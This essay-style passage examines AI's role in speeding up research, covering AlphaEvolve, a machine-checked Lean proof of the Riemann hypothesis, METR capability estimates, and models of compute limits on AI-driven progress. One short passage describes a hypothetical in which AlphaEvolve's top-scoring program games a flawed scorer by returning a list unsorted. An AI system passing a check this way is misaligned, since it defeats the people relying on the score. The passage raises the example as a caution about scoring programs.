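Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, shows what happens when a model proposes the variants and a computer tests them. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. The system then repeats the following steps:

1. It selects earlier programs from a database and shows them, with their scores, to a language model.
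2. The model suggests changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs the new version.
4. The database stores promising versions, which later rounds can improve or combine.

In cultural evolution terms, the model supplies guided variation, and the database automates payoff-biased copying. The results got worse when the team removed either the repeated rounds of selection or the background information given to the model, so accumulation and the model's knowledge each contributed.

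AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method had needed 49. There are far too many possible methods to try them all, but a computer can check any one of them almost immediately.

AlphaEvolve also recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity by improving how the company assigns jobs to machines. It sped up one part of the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models, by 23%, which shortened the whole training process by 1%. Since Gemini models generate AlphaEvolve's suggestions, this is recursive self-improvement, but it is weak because saving 1% of training time leads to too few further improvements to sustain a chain of improvements.

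AlphaEvolve's results can only be as good as its scoring program. If the scorer measures how fast a program sorts a list but doesn't check that the output is in order, the top-scoring program may be one that returns the list unsorted.

### A proof that nobody has read through

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Alpöge published no conventional paper, and Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

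Even so, it took only a day for the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), to certify the proof. They established four things:

- The statement in Lean means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
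- The code proves exactly that statement. Two separate tools compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several independent programs checked this, including two that come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

Only the first point requires people to judge what the mathematics means, and the statement is short enough to read. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes further checks at the University of Waterloo. One independently written program checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors.

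A quick test also makes a proof easier to improve. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. One thorough check took five hours. Mathematicians can cut or rearrange a long proof and learn within hours whether it still holds, whereas blacksmiths, who improved the axe without a theory of why it worked, had to judge each version by using it.

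Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and the guide still rests on thirteen claims that it doesn't prove outright. The mathematicians are like cooks who process manioc without knowing why each step matters, except that the mathematicians know the proof is correct, while the cooks have only their community's past health to go by.

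Lean also gives mathematics a strong ratchet. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that anyone can reuse the results in Mathlib, so working in Lean becomes easier and faster as more people contribute. Each checked result is a stable part, like the ten-piece units that Hora assembled into watches, and later users don't have to check it again.

### Where no program can check the answer

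A computer can verify a theorem from its proof alone. Whether a drug is safe depends on what happens in people's bodies, and some harms take years to appear. A program can predict the outcome, but someone must still test the prediction.

If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, testing becomes the bottleneck. Extra ideas can still help, because a laboratory can choose better ones to test. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month, and AI increases its supply from 10 to 50 a month. If it could rank the ideas perfectly, the ones it tested would be about 1.4 standard deviations better on average. If the correlation between its ranking and the ideas' true value were only 0.3, the gain would be about 0.4 standard deviations. If its ranking were no better than chance, the 40 extra ideas would not help.

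An AI that judges ideas well could speed up even slow sciences considerably by choosing better ideas to test. Researchers would still have to wait for each result, just as farmers who choose better seeds still have to wait until harvest to compare them.

### How well AI does AI research

In AI research, a computer can measure the speed of a program or how well a model predicts text. It is much harder to measure whether a research question is worth asking, or whether a surprising result means what it seems to.

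AI systems have improved quickly at tasks with a clear measure of success. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts this time at about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 40 minutes for 2024 and 12 hours for early 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

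The tasks in such tests cover only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks, from watching training runs for faults to deciding whether a method is promising enough to scale up. It notes that METR's tasks leave out work such as coordinating five projects with no clear criterion of success.

AI systems have done worse on open-ended questions. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports an experiment that gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors may have preferred answers like their own.

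### Whether AI progress has sped up

Researchers agree that the methods for training AI are improving fast. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, which would halve the computing power needed for a given result every four or five months. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such progress has contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, though a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that "most" could leave out the largest ones.

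Patel and Han's two gains amount to only about 1.9-fold a year if they multiply. A lower figure is expected, because their small runs left out reinforcement learning and companies' secret methods. But the difference shows how much an estimate of progress depends on what it covers.

Fast research is not necessarily accelerating, and if it is, AI may not be the cause. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. The writer nostalgebraist proposes another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and the reason may simply be that it made the same one-off change a year later.

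The same question applies to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen text from the company's own code. Their error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The figures can't rule this out, because a backlog and a lasting speed-up would produce much the same figures for the first few months.

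Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use long answers. A model could get much better at predicting the next word without improving as much at tasks that take many steps.

Google DeepMind sets one threshold for its models' ability to automate AI research and another for their ability to accelerate it. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, the documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing such a threshold by the end of 2027.

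AI could also contribute a great deal to research without speeding up progress. If good ideas are becoming harder to find, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. This would not be the runaway process some forecasts describe, because each gain would only offset the growing difficulty of the next.

### Limits from computing power and experiments

AI researchers need computing power to find out whether their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

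progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

where labour includes work by people and AI. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when AI multiplies the amount of labour.

| Increase in labour | Same computing power | Computing power grows equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 12.6 times | 100 times |

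A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If Anthropic increased labour productivity and computing power equally, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect. Tadepalli therefore reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. One could also attribute the extra computing power to AI, since AI made the investment worthwhile. Forecasts should still treat the two separately, because a company has to buy chips and electricity or take them from other uses.

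Anthropic's staff describe a similar shift. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), published on the AI-written site Barlark, quotes one researcher as saying that people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were limited only by ideas and computing power, and no longer by writing code.

Computing power has been growing very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing, including the cost of serving customers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that pace, Anthropic would be spending about $10 trillion a year in four more years, roughly a third of US economic output. Growth will therefore have to slow before then, and further acceleration would have to come mostly from better methods.

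Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers whether better methods would be enough if computing power stayed almost constant. In many models, the answer depends on

*r* = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If AI does the research, progress keeps getting faster when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1. The value of *r* plays a similar role to the number of further improvements each improvement makes possible.

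Past data could make *r* look too high, because some methods work better in larger training runs, and companies have been making their runs larger. In Davidson's invented example, a company's 2026 model used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. With the smaller 2025 budget, the new methods might have given only a 2.5-fold gain. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these figures, so *r* would be about a quarter lower. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, but even a small one would matter if *r* is close to 1.

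Methods whose benefits depend on scale are also harder to test in small experiments. AI developers try most ideas in small training runs, as the Wright brothers tried wings in a wind tunnel. Davidson gives another invented example, a method that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small run but fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. A researcher who saw only the small run might discard the method. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, so a company that had to finish one before planning the next could complete three or four a year, however fast its AI systems worked.

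Better predictions from small runs would reduce this delay, and AI systems could help make them. But tests of finished systems may become slower as the systems take on longer work. If an AI works ten times as fast as a person, it can finish a programming project that would take the person a year in about five weeks, and its developers can then judge the result. If the project is to run a business or develop a drug, customers and patients won't respond ten times as fast, so the developers may have to wait a year or longer.
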